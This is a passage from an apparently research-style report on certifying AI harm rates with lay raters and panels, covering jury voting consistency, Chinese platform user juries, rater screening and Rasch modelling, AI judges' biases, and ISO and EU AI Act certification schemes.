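Averaging many ratings usually makes them more reliable, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, so it may seem odd that combining votes made decisions less consistent. The explanation may be that the groups were divided. Suppose that each person leans one way on a type of case and votes with that leaning three times in four. A person then repeats their own vote 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. How often a panel of five repeats its majority verdict depends on how its members lean:

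| How the five members lean | Chance that the panel repeats its verdict |
|---|---|
| All five the same way | 81% |
| Four one way, one the other | 67% |
| Three one way, two the other | 53% |

Voting makes a panel's verdict more consistent than its members' individual judgments when most members lean the same way. When they split three to two, one person changing their vote can reverse the verdict, so the panel is less consistent than its members. This would explain Hu's result if many cases divided the groups almost evenly.

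The formula applies to average scores, not majority votes. If three of five people flag an output the first time and two the second time, the average falls only from 60% to 40%, but the majority verdict reverses. Averages can therefore work well even for difficult judgments. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of how people want platforms to handle misleading posts, cites research in which the average judgment of 16 or more crowdworkers was as good as the average of three journalists.

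A certifier that needs a verdict on each output could report how many of those verdicts turned on a single vote.

### What happens during the discussion

Hu and colleagues attribute the juries' consistency partly to group polarisation, in which discussion hardens the opinion most members held at the start. Suppose a jury in the example above begins split three to two, and discussion wins over the two dissenters. When the same five people meet again, they all lean the same way and repeat their verdict about 81% of the time instead of 53%. But another jury that happened to begin three to two in the other direction would become just as consistent about the opposite verdict. Discussion could therefore make each jury more consistent with itself without making two juries agree more often.

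Polarisation also makes a verdict look better supported than it is. A certifier that sees only a unanimous decision cannot tell whether the members agreed from the start or some of them gave in.

The best argument for letting lay juries deliberate is that one informed member can correct the others. If most members do not recognise that a drug dose is dangerous, a panel that only votes will usually approve it. In a discussion, a member who knows the drug can explain the danger, though the others may not listen. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the research as mixed. In some tasks, independent judgments work better because they limit the influence of weaker members, while in others people judge better after working together or seeing one another's assessments.

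An experiment by Douglas Guilbeault and Damon Centola, described in Reissman's *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree on Controversial Content*, produced far more agreement than Hu's. The researchers asked 620 people with experience of content moderation to classify violent or offensive images, some alone and others in networks of 50. In each round, the software paired network members at random. One member of each pair saw three images, one of them highlighted, and had 30 seconds to choose a violation tag for it or "Do Not Remove". The partner used the tag to guess which image was highlighted. Both earned money for a correct guess and lost money for a wrong one. By the end, people working alone agreed on 38% of the images, while agreement in the eight networks was nearly perfect. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 23 percentage points.

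This is weak evidence about harm judgments because the payments rewarded people for choosing a tag that a stranger would understand, even if they didn't believe it was the right one. Paying people to match a partner doesn't by itself explain why networks that never met would choose the same tags. Centola argues that interaction filters out individual quirks, but separate networks might also settle on the most obvious tag because it is the easiest to guess. A certifier that paid its raters for agreement could get very consistent verdicts in the same way, even if none of them had thought hard about the harm.

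Research on courtroom juries does not settle whether discussion helps. Researchers can rarely observe real criminal juries deliberating, and Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, notes that some of the most prominent research programmes have reached opposing conclusions. Some evidence suggests that deliberating online is not a handicap. The ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* describes a study that compared 24 mock juries meeting in person with 30 meeting online and found nearly identical results on most measures. All the juries used the same civil trial materials, so the study did not test whether a jury would repeat its verdict.

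A certifier could keep some of the benefit of discussion and still record how members initially disagreed. Members would rate each output privately, read one another's anonymous reasons, and then privately rate it again. Comparing the two rounds would show how much the exchange changed the harm rate. If several panels did this separately, the certifier could also see whether the exchange moved the panels' ratings closer together or further apart.

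### User juries on Chinese platforms

The social media platform Weibo has used lay panels on a much larger scale than any certifier would need. Under Sina Weibo's rules (2012), a pool of 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary users judged disputes about personal attacks, harassment, impersonation, plagiarism and breaches of privacy. For each case, the system drew 21 members at random, excluding people from the same province as the accused user. They had 72 hours to vote and give their reasons. A verdict required at least 11 votes, with one side ahead. If three rounds failed to produce a verdict, the accused user was cleared. Panels of nine from a separate pool of experts judged cases of false information.

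A 6–5 vote could therefore decide a case, and a small turnout made the verdict depend more on chance. If 40% of the pool would vote against a particular post, two committees of 21 would reach different verdicts 29% of the time at full turnout, and 37% of the time if only 11 members of each voted.

In one study of content moderation by user juries, the chance assignment of jurors affected the votes. *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation*, a preprint, uses chance differences in jurors' leniency to estimate how a vote against a user changed that user's later behaviour. On average, sanctioned users posted far fewer offensive terms afterwards, but only briefly, and the effect did not appear among women sanctioned by the mostly male committees. The method works only if the assignment of jurors noticeably changes the votes, but it does not show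 how often different jurors would have reversed the verdict.

Zhao and Hu (2025) nevertheless found, in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo’s Community-driven Content Moderation System*, that the committees' votes were usually one-sided. They analysed 11 million cases that users reported between 2012 and 2021, some of which went to juries. The one-sided votes may reflect the platform's choice of cases more than the jurors' reliability, even though Weibo's rules reserved obvious violations for its own staff. The jurors' written reasons also showed their motivation declining over time, and people who have stopped reading carefully can agree by voting the same way out of habit.

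Weibo in effect suspended the juries in 2014, for reasons that remain unclear, and revived them in 2021 as a council in which users have a weaker role. For *Boundaries of Speech in the Community's Eye*, Wang, Zhou and Chen collected 8,654 posts that council members had voted on. They say it is still unclear whether the system regulates speech effectively.

Jurors on Weibo and the shopping site Taobao voted independently, so neither system shows how discussion affects verdicts. Taobao provides better evidence of how a panel's make-up affects them. Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* covers more than 630,000 disputes between buyers and sellers from June 2016 to February 2018. About 155,500 volunteers cast 6.2 million votes, and the median case took 73 minutes. Sellers complained that the juries were biased, because 80% of the jurors were buyers.

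The complaint was partly justified. Jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to side with the seller in the same case. The gap was larger in close cases and when the results Taobao sent to jurors suggested that their own side was losing too often. But in a simulation based on these data, the bias changed the outcome of at most 2% of cases, because a preference of this size matters only when the vote is close.

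Even a 2% bias could be too much for a certifier. If a similar bias always pushed verdicts towards "harmless", it could lower a harm rate from 4% to 2%, and a system that should fail a 3% limit would pass. The Taobao disputes were about refunds, so the 2% figure does not apply directly to harm judgments, but a small bias in one direction is a bigger problem for a harm rate than for separate disputes.

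In the simulation, raising the number of votes needed to win from seven to 16 reduced the number of outcomes the bias affected by only 4% to 17%, and could double the time to a verdict. Adding jurors helped so little partly because larger panels had to draw on less experienced jurors, who were more biased. The gap between buyers and sellers was as large as 23 percentage points among complete beginners, but 95% smaller among jurors with median experience. Kwan and colleagues found that sending close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to beginners would reduce the effect of the bias by at least 40%.

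Kwan and colleagues think jurors learned from practice and from contact with the other side's problems. Jurors may also learn to predict the majority. Sixth Tone, a news site that covers China, quotes a juror on a food app who often feels she is guessing what most people think instead of judging for herself. If lay raters can see how their votes compare with the panel's, a certifier may mistake this guessing for growing competence. The certifier could avoid this by withholding the panel's results until the work is finished.

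### Simulated juries and selective panels

Software can also show how much the choice of jurors matters. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that predicts how individual people would rate a comment's toxicity. The user decides which groups should sit on the jury and in what proportions, as The Stanford Daily explains in *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation*. The system then draws matching people from the annotators in its training data and predicts each person's rating. It repeats the draw 100 times, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. It also gives an example of a differently composed jury that would have reversed the result.

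When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of classifications differed from those of a standard classifier. The overall share of comments classified as toxic may have changed much less, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the differences may also come from the software rather than the moderators' choices. Comparing their juries with a default jury in the same system would isolate the effect of those choices.

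Drawing 100 juries removes most of the effect of chance in selecting jurors but, like enlarging a real panel, makes the result depend more on which groups the user chose. The simulated jurors also never talk to one another, and predictions about people may fail on new kinds of harm. The reversing jury is probably the most useful feature for a certifier. If replacing one member in ten would change the verdict on an output, the certifier should treat that output as disputed and let real people judge it.

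*Venire* (2024) describes a system that uses machine learning in a similar way but leaves the verdict to people. It identifies cases on which a community's moderators are likely to disagree and sends each one to several moderators. The paper cites studies in which moderators disagreed in as many as 16% and 23% of cases, and argues that sending every case to a panel would create far too much work. If one case in five goes to a panel of five and the rest go to one person, the average case needs 1.8 judgments instead of five.

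In certification, this method could miss the errors that matter most. It sends outputs to a panel when people disagree about them, so it would not send a dose that nobody recognises as wrong. It also leaves accidental flags on ordinary outputs uncorrected.

A simpler version would give a second review only to the outputs that the first rater flags. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 outputs (2%) are harmful, and one rater flags about 65, of which 16 are harmful. If five equally accurate people then judged those 65 by majority vote and made their mistakes independently, they would confirm about 15 of the harmful outputs and almost none of the harmless ones. The measured rate would be 1.5%, much closer to the true 2% than the first rater's 6.5%. This would take about 1,325 ratings, compared with 5,000 if five people judged every output. The remaining error comes mostly from harms that the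 first rater missed, so the certifier would also need a panel to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

### Finding faults is not the same as grading

Lay people have done useful work auditing AI systems, such as the bias reports from WeAudit's 45 users, which ten practitioners reviewed. But a group can be good at finding faults even if its members are inconsistent. Suppose each of 45 people independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. Any two of them would rarely report the same fault, but the developer would probably still hear about it.

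The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each person has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless picture, at least one of 45 people will object to it 90% of the time. These false alarms do little harm when the aim is to find problems, since someone can check the reports and discard the mistaken ones. But if a certifier counted every picture with at least one report as a failure, nearly every system would fail.

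People looking for faults also choose where to look. A user who suspects that an image generator draws all nurses as women will try prompts about nurses, then perhaps doctors and cleaners. The share of biased pictures in that search shows how good the suspicion was, not how often customers will see biased pictures. To grade a system, a certifier needs to choose the sample without regard to what the raters expect to find, and to record the outputs they considered harmless as well as those they reported.

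Letting users search freely for faults could still contribute to certification. The faults they find can become test prompts for the next system, or reveal a type of harm that the certifier's sample left out. A serious fault could also be enough to block a certificate, even if the measured rate is low, provided the certifier sets that rule beforehand. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because its value depends on how many people looked, for how long and with what knowledge.

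### Does the public prefer lay or expert panels?

Americans generally regard expert panels as more legitimate than simple lay juries. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 US Facebook users decisions to remove or keep disputed posts, and attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, for a total score between 5 and 25. Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 higher than algorithms. The researchers had expected juries to score highest. When asked which process was the least impartial, 36% named juries and 8% named experts.

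Whether people agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each one-point increase in a participant's agreement with the decision raised the score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between experts and juries. A company that fails a test may therefore call the panel illegitimate regardless of who sits on it.

A much larger survey suggests that a well-designed lay jury can close the gap with experts. Martel and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a hypothetical jury's decision on whether online content was "harmfully misleading", and to rate the jury on a seven-point scale. A basic lay jury of three people averaged 3.40 and a basic expert panel 4.01. Lay juries scored higher when they had 30 members, when each member had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, or when members discussed the content. A nationally representative jury with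 all three features scored 4.21, about the same as a panel of subject specialists who did not discuss the content (4.17). Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

These scores describe what people will accept, and people can accept an unreliable process. In Pan's experiment, the researchers assigned the decisions at random, so the "expert" decisions were no better than the others, but participants gave them more authority because of the label. In Martel's survey, increasing a lay jury from 30 members to 3,000 did not increase its perceived legitimacy. But if a single rater's reliability were 0.10, the same increase would raise the reliability of the jury's average rating from 0.77 to almost 1. The survey participants also valued discussion. In Hu's experiment, discussion helped juries repeat their decisions, partly by entrenching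 the first majority.

A certifier therefore has to earn public acceptance and test consistency separately, and the two aims can conflict. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* cites an argument by the legal scholar Nesson that juries make outcomes legitimate by giving a definitive judgment that, in principle, any other jury would have reached on the same evidence. If a certifier has two juries judge the same system and publishes conflicting results, it may lose some of that legitimacy. But buyers would then know that the certificate depended on which jury the company happened to get.

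## How can the competence of a lay rater be tested?

A certifier can test lay raters before hiring them, check on them while they work, and estimate from their finished ratings how strict and how consistent each one is. These methods are fairly good at catching people who don't read what they rate, but much worse at telling poor judgment from an unusual opinion, because many harm judgments have no agreed answer to compare a rating with.

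### Entry tests

In an entry test, candidates judge items whose answers the organisers have already fixed, and only those who match enough of the answers start work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, gave such a test to 32 annotators who were to classify research papers on the security of AI systems that look up documents. The annotators had backgrounds in fields such as machine learning and privacy. Each had to score at least 95% on 100 calibration items, and all 32 scored between 95% and 98%.

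Nobody failed, so the results give no evidence that the test would have stopped an incompetent annotator, though these were trained specialists and perhaps all were competent. The scores are also oddly close together. If each annotator had a 97% chance of getting each item right and made mistakes independently, two or three of the 32 would probably have failed and about six would have scored 99% or 100%. Nearly everyone may have missed the same few items, perhaps because the official answers were debatable, or people may have been allowed to try again. Outsiders cannot check, because the individual results are confidential and the coordinators are the only source for the pass rate.

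Liu's annotators scored high on their test, but this did not carry over to every part of the real work. On one question, about how a paper related to copyright or ownership, they agreed on only 74.3% of 824 papers (a kappa of 0.55). Two people who are each right at least 95% of the time would agree on at least 90%. A certifier could check whether its own test separates good raters from poor ones by giving it to people who should fail, such as recruits who have not read the rules.

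Short tests let many weak raters through. SafeTutors, for instance, requires 80% on 15 or 30 practice items. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 30% chance of reaching 80% on 15 items, but only a 2% chance on 100. The certifier also needs separate scores for harmful and harmless items, because if 5 of 100 test items are harmful, a person who never flags anything scores 95%.

Even separate scores for harmful and harmless items provide little information about how often a rater wrongly flags harmless outputs. When harm is rare, these false flags can easily reverse a verdict. On 50 harmless items, a rater who wrongly flags 1% of such outputs would make no mistakes 61% of the time, and one who wrongly flags 3% would still make none 22% of the time.

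Some projects test raters as a group instead of individually. For *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), three native speakers of each of three Nigerian languages labelled 100 tweets. If a group's agreement was below 60%, the researchers retrained its members and gave them another 100. Failing this test does not show which member is at fault, and a group that tries often enough may pass by luck.

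### Checks during the work

Raters who pass an entry test can still stop paying attention later, so a certifier can hide gold items, which are outputs with a known correct rating, among the ordinary outputs. Gold items can detect inattention but not weak judgment on borderline outputs, because those seldom have a correct rating that anyone could establish in advance.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, checked whether raters were paying attention without grading their opinions about what was hateful. They had 11,143 crowdworkers rate the hatefulness of 50,000 social media comments, in batches of 26. Six in each batch were reference comments that the researchers knew were about a group, such as a religion or nationality, and they tested whether workers noticed the group.

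A careful worker should have found a group in about 18 of the 26 comments. Many workers found one in about 19, but a second cluster found one in only one comment. Workers who reported no group could skip most of the remaining questions, which gave them an incentive to report none. Kennedy and colleagues removed everyone who found a group in fewer than 20% of comments. A certifier could avoid this incentive by making "harmless" take as long to enter as "harmful".

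Speed checks catch people who click through without reading. Workers in Kennedy's project took a median of 49 minutes and were paid $7 however long they took. The researchers felt ethically bound to pay even for unusable answers, and experienced workers may have known this. But a speed check misses anyone who leaves the page open while doing something else, and it can penalise fast readers.

A check for uniform answers catches raters who give every output the same answer, but when harm is rare it can also flag careful raters. If 1% of a system's outputs are harmful, a random set of 100 contains no harmful output 37% of the time, and a perfect rater would then call all 100 harmless. Uniform answers are good evidence of carelessness only if the certifier has added outputs that any careful reader would call harmful.

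Giving raters the same item twice tests whether they judge it consistently. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* argues that this is particularly useful for subjective tasks, since people can be consistent with themselves even when they disagree with one another. The test catches random clicking but misses consistent mistakes, so someone who always answers "harmless" would pass. The pass mark also has to allow for normal inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues found that the crowdworkers they tested repeated about 74% of their answers on difficult items about offensive language. If a certifier required 16 matches out of 20, raters with a 75% chance of repeating each answer would fail 59% of the time.

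Screening can more than double the cost of crowdworkers' answers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" meant one person or several, and had to discard 23 of 41 crowdworkers. This raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

### Careless raters and dissenters

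The easiest check is to score raters by how often they agree with other raters, because it needs no items with known correct labels. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a project that used such scores to settle disputes about hateful tweets. When two annotators disagreed about an English or German tweet, the organisers used the label from the "more reliable" one, meaning the one whose earlier labels had matched other people's more often. Annotators with unusual views would therefore tend to be overruled even if they read every tweet carefully.

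Suppose that the majority of a large panel calls 80% of outputs harmless, and that a minority takes the opposite view on one output in five. People who read an output give their own view of it 90% of the time. Five kinds of rater would score as follows:

| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Repeats own answers | Correct on clear cases, half of them harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the majority's views | 90% | 82% | 90% |
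| Careful, shares the minority's views | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Shares the majority's views but clicks at random on 40% of outputs | 74% | 62% | 74% |
| Always answers "harmless" | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Always clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the certifier removed every rater who agreed with the majority less than 75% of the time, it would remove the careful dissenter as well as the careless raters, but keep the person who never reads anything.

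Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found much the same problem in real data. They used two datasets that still included the answers of people whom the original researchers had rejected as spammers. One was DICES, with 19 spammers among 123 raters of chatbot safety, and the other was an opinion survey with 40 among 207 crowdworkers. Fleisig and colleagues tried three ways of finding the spammers from their answers alone:

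- each rater's average kappa with the others
- CrowdTruth, which scores agreement but makes allowance for ambiguous items
- MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of spamming

In DICES, kappa and MACE separated spammers from genuine raters slightly better than removing nobody did, but only when they removed few people, and they worked best when removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. In the survey, no method ever did better than removing nobody. When any method removed more than about 5% of raters, the average answers generally moved further from those of the genuine raters.

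Fleisig and colleagues also added simulated spammers. All three methods were good at finding those who clicked at random, but kappa and CrowdTruth failed on those who always gave the most common answer. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out varied their answers unusually little. This last finding may be partly circular, because giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons for rejecting raters from DICES. People who clicked at random may have gone unnoticed and been counted as genuine. The evidence is also thin, since only two of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered had the information they needed.

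Testing raters only on clear cases is probably the best remedy. In the table, both careful raters score 90% on clear cases and all the others score lower. The certifier should not let the majority alone decide which cases are clear, but could choose outputs on which nearly everyone in every group agreed in a pilot. Such a test does not show how well someone judges disputed outputs, but nobody can grade those answers without taking a side. Where facts settle the matter, as with drug doses, experts can set the correct answer.

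Comparing raters with their own earlier answers also avoids penalizing them for disagreeing with others, but someone who always answers "harmless" would get the highest score. A certifier would also need to test raters on clear cases, including many harmful outputs. Fleisig and colleagues likewise recommend unambiguous test questions, as well as records such as how much time each person spent.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) scored raters against their own group. Their statistical model extends MACE by allowing each group its own correct answer to each item. They tested it on 150 simulated raters, split 80/20 between two groups. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

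The simulation favoured this method because all the members of a group shared one view, as the method assumes. Real groups are much less uniform, as the DIVE ratings of AI-generated images showed, so the method would still make many people who disagree with their own group look careless. It also needs enough raters from small groups. If each item were rated by five people drawn at random from a pool like the simulated one, a third of the items would have no rater from the minority.

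### Estimating severity and consistency

Low agreement can also mean that a rater is consistently stricter than the others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, one new annotator found stigma in two-thirds of the items and agreed with the two returning annotators only slightly more than expected by chance (AC1 of 0.08 and 0.11). Screening raters by agreement would have removed this person without showing whether their answers were erratic or reflected a consistently low threshold for stigma.

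The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical method that can separate the two. It was designed for assessments in which human judges give the marks. Kennedy and colleagues used it on ten questions about each comment, such as whether the comment was insulting, dehumanised a group or called for violence. If Pₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives answer *k* to question *i* about comment *n*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next less hateful answer, then:

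log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θₙ is how hateful the comment is, and δᵢ is how hateful a comment has to be before people tend to say yes to the question. αⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from one answer to the next. "Severity" is used as in exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks, so a rater with a high α is harder to convince and flags fewer comments. A yes-or-no question has only one step, so τ drops out.

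Kennedy and colleagues estimated a difficulty of 0.86 for the question of whether a comment was hate speech. The table applies the formula to three comments from their study and to two raters, whose severities of −0.5 and 1.2 come from an illustration in the paper.

| Comment | Hatefulness (θ) | Chance that rater A (α = −0.5) says yes | Chance that rater B (α = 1.2) says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to get a job and be a better person | −0.50 | 30% | 7% |
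| Abuse telling an immigrant to learn the language | 1.18 | 69% | 29% |
| Call to deport or kill an ethnic group | 2.69 | 91% | 65% |

For rater A and the abusive comment, the right-hand side of the formula is 1.18 − 0.86 + 0.5 = 0.82, so the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^−0.82), or 69%. The two raters will often disagree, but neither is careless. Rater A's odds of saying yes are 5.5 times rater B's for every comment, and both are most likely to say yes to the worst one.

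Software finds the combination of values that best fits the ratings. This works only if the raters have comments in common, directly or through other raters. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a person who flagged a lot had a low threshold or had been given worse comments. Kennedy and colleagues had four people rate each ordinary comment. Hundreds of people rated the reference comments, which helped link the batches.

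The same calculation gives a measure of consistency, called *infit*. For yes-or-no answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, it is:

infit = Σ(answer − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted chance of a yes, and both sums run over all the rater's answers. The expected infit is 1. If rater A said no to the first comment in the table and yes to the other two, infit would be 0.38. If A instead said yes to the first two and no to the call for killing, it would be 2.8, because that pattern is so unlikely. Three answers are far too few to judge a rater, but the raters in Kennedy's project answered up to ten questions on each of 26 comments.

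Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose infit was above 1.9, which suggests erratic answers, or below 0.37, which suggests the rater favoured certain answers. Together with the check on whether workers noticed groups, this removed 24% of raters. Further checks, including those for time taken, skipped questions and extreme severity, brought the total to 31.6%.

Removing people for extreme severity fits poorly with a method that is supposed to correct for severity. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters with different severities should disagree, and that what matters is whether each applies the questions consistently. An extreme severity estimate may come from a spammer who always gave the same answer or from someone with an unusual but sincere view of hate speech.

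Consistent raters can also have a high infit if they are strict about some subjects and not others. The strictest of Hakimi's TikTok raters, for example, stood out on welfare but not on every subject, so that person's answers would look erratic if each rater had only one severity value. Researchers can estimate a separate severity for each rater on each subject, but this requires many more ratings from each person.

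A certifier would benefit most when comparing panels. If two panels judge some of the same outputs, the certifier can estimate how strict each one is and adjust both harm rates to a common standard, which someone still has to choose.

### Crowdworkers who let AI answer

Crowdworkers can now pass their questions to an AI model, and researchers know little about how many do. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 of 100 reported seeing answers written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. Only five of the 44 had used detection tools, and none of these tools is always reliable. Some researchers disable copying and pasting or add puzzles meant to stop bots, but workers can get around both.

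These figures count researchers, not AI-written answers, and there seems to be no published estimate for harm ratings. Detection may well be harder for harm ratings because a rater usually chooses an option, which leaves no text for software to examine.

The usual tests could even favour raters who rely on AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text-labelling tasks of published studies with language models and with 165 American crowdworkers. The models agreed with other human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another, and better than the crowdworkers did. The tasks were not about harm, but if harm ratings follow the same pattern, a certifier that keeps the raters who agree most with others may be selecting those who let AI answer.

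Even raters who only consult an AI model may change their answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and were more confident but no faster than those who saw none. When the researchers used the resulting labels to score AI models, some scores rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a certifier's raters consult the system under test, or a closely related one, the system's own answers could therefore influence its score.

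Supervising raters would be safer than relying on software to detect AI use. It would cost more per hour, but local raters can be cheaper than crowdworkers once discarded work is counted, as the students in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* were.

### AI judges

A certifier could instead use AI models openly, either to check lay raters or to replace them. Their agreement with human harm ratings depends heavily on the model and the task. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on hate speech in English and Spanish. The best model had kappas of about 0.3 with the human majority, and the other two were close to zero. The prompts probably lowered their scores, because they required one-word answers and didn't define hate speech.

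Larger models have come close to human raters on some tasks. Bentley and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rate the same chatbot conversations about suicide risk as their clinicians. Adding it as an extra rater only changed reliability from 0.77 to 0.76. But in the most common type of disagreement, about 46 of 232 cases, GPT-4o gave a rating of high potential for harm where a clinician gave a rating of best practice.

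In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI judges agreed with people (kappa 0.74) at least as well as people agreed with one another on whether a model's final answers were unsafe. The test used only 80 examples, which the researchers had balanced. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts judged whether counsellors' replies were harmful. They agreed 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 because one label was so common that chance alone would have produced at least 64% agreement.

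Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison between AI judges. In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues tested ten models in May 2024 on toxic text in 28 languages. Llama Guard, a 2023 safety classifier, matched human labels most often, but after the correction it ranked almost last and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo ranked first. The models recognised insults, violence and sexual content much better than bias or subtle slights. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI judges also recognised violent content better than unsafe advice on regulated subjects such as finance. Different judges in that study also contradicted one another about the same input.

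High average agreement can hide a consistent difference in values. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the DICES conversations. It matched the crowd's average better than about 80% of individual raters did. But GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters rated unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on subjects such as health or law. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most raters did not, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased statement or failed to object to one.

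GPT-4 also could not predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe. Newer models may do better, but a certifier that wants separate harm rates for different groups would have to test them on this before using them in place of people.

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). Sachdeva and Boudol put Kennedy's ten questions to nine models, from Llama 3.3 (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026), and placed the models on the same Rasch scale as the human raters. The models ranked comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.92. But all nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human, so a panel of AI judges could fail a system that a human panel would pass.

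Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. If a certifier replaced its AI judge with a newer one, the measured rate of harm could fall even if the system under test had not changed.

Correcting for an AI judge's severity is no simpler than correcting for a person's. All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested flagged comments about Muslims especially readily, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by 24% to 46% for the four least capable models.

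If a lay rater's verdict differs from an AI judge's, the certifier should re-examine the output but should not count the difference against the rater. Scoring raters by their agreement with an AI judge would penalise those whose verdicts don't match its biases and reward those who secretly use AI to answer. Raters should also give their verdict before they see the judge's.

AI judges are better suited to comparing systems than to measuring a harm rate. Piot and colleagues found that even their small models ranked hate speech classifiers in much the same order as human labels did. A certifier could use an AI judge to compare each update of a system with the certified version, and recall the human panel if the update looked worse.

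## Who vets the auditors in existing certification schemes?

In an established certification scheme, a higher body checks the certifier, and the certifier checks its auditors. This gives buyers some reason to trust a verdict they cannot test themselves. The main standards and laws for certifying AI require assessors to be competent, but none appears to require that assessors reach a minimum level of agreement or that lay people take part. Most also set their competence requirements for examining a company's procedures, which takes different skills from judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

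### The usual chain of vetting

A company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, hires a certifier, which sends auditors to read policies, sample records and interview staff. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires the certifier to define what its auditors need to know, check that they know it, and periodically watch each of them at work. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors should know about AI.

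A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks certifiers. It reviews a certifier's procedures and files and sends assessors to observe some audits. If they are satisfied, it accredits the certifier for a particular kind of work and checks again later. Accreditation bodies also review one another under international agreements, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. But accreditation is usually voluntary, and a firm without it can still sell certificates.

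This chain mostly checks how auditors work. An assessor who observes an audit can see whether the auditor asked for the right records and gave a reason for each finding, but not whether another auditor would have reached the same findings. To learn that, the accreditation body would need two teams to audit the same company independently, which would be expensive.

ISO/IEC 17024 covers the certification of people, such as inspectors who look for cracks in metal. Its 2012 edition comes closest to a reliability requirement, because certifiers must periodically check that their examinations are fair, valid and reliable. However, an examination can measure candidates consistently without ensuring that those who pass will agree with one another. The annotators who classified AI security papers all passed their entry test, but on one question they disagreed about a quarter of the papers.

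A scheme under ISO/IEC 17024 could certify individual harm raters, but they would need training and an examination, and would then no longer really be lay raters.

Certifying a management system also doesn't involve testing what a model produces. An auditor might find that a company records every complaint about harmful answers, assigns someone to investigate it and reviews the results each quarter, while its chatbot still gives harmful answers to 5% of questions. Good management should reduce harm over time, but a buyer can't learn from the certificate how often the chatbot gives harmful answers.

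Some newer schemes add tests of a system's behaviour. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, in which an accountant examines a firm's controls, with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents and a retest every quarter. In such a scheme, the certifier needs people who can judge outputs as well as people who can judge controls.

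### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, governments designate the certifiers, called "notified bodies", that may assess AI systems needing an outside check before they go on sale. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and have enough staff with experience of the relevant AI systems, data and computing. National authorities monitor these bodies and can withdraw their designation.

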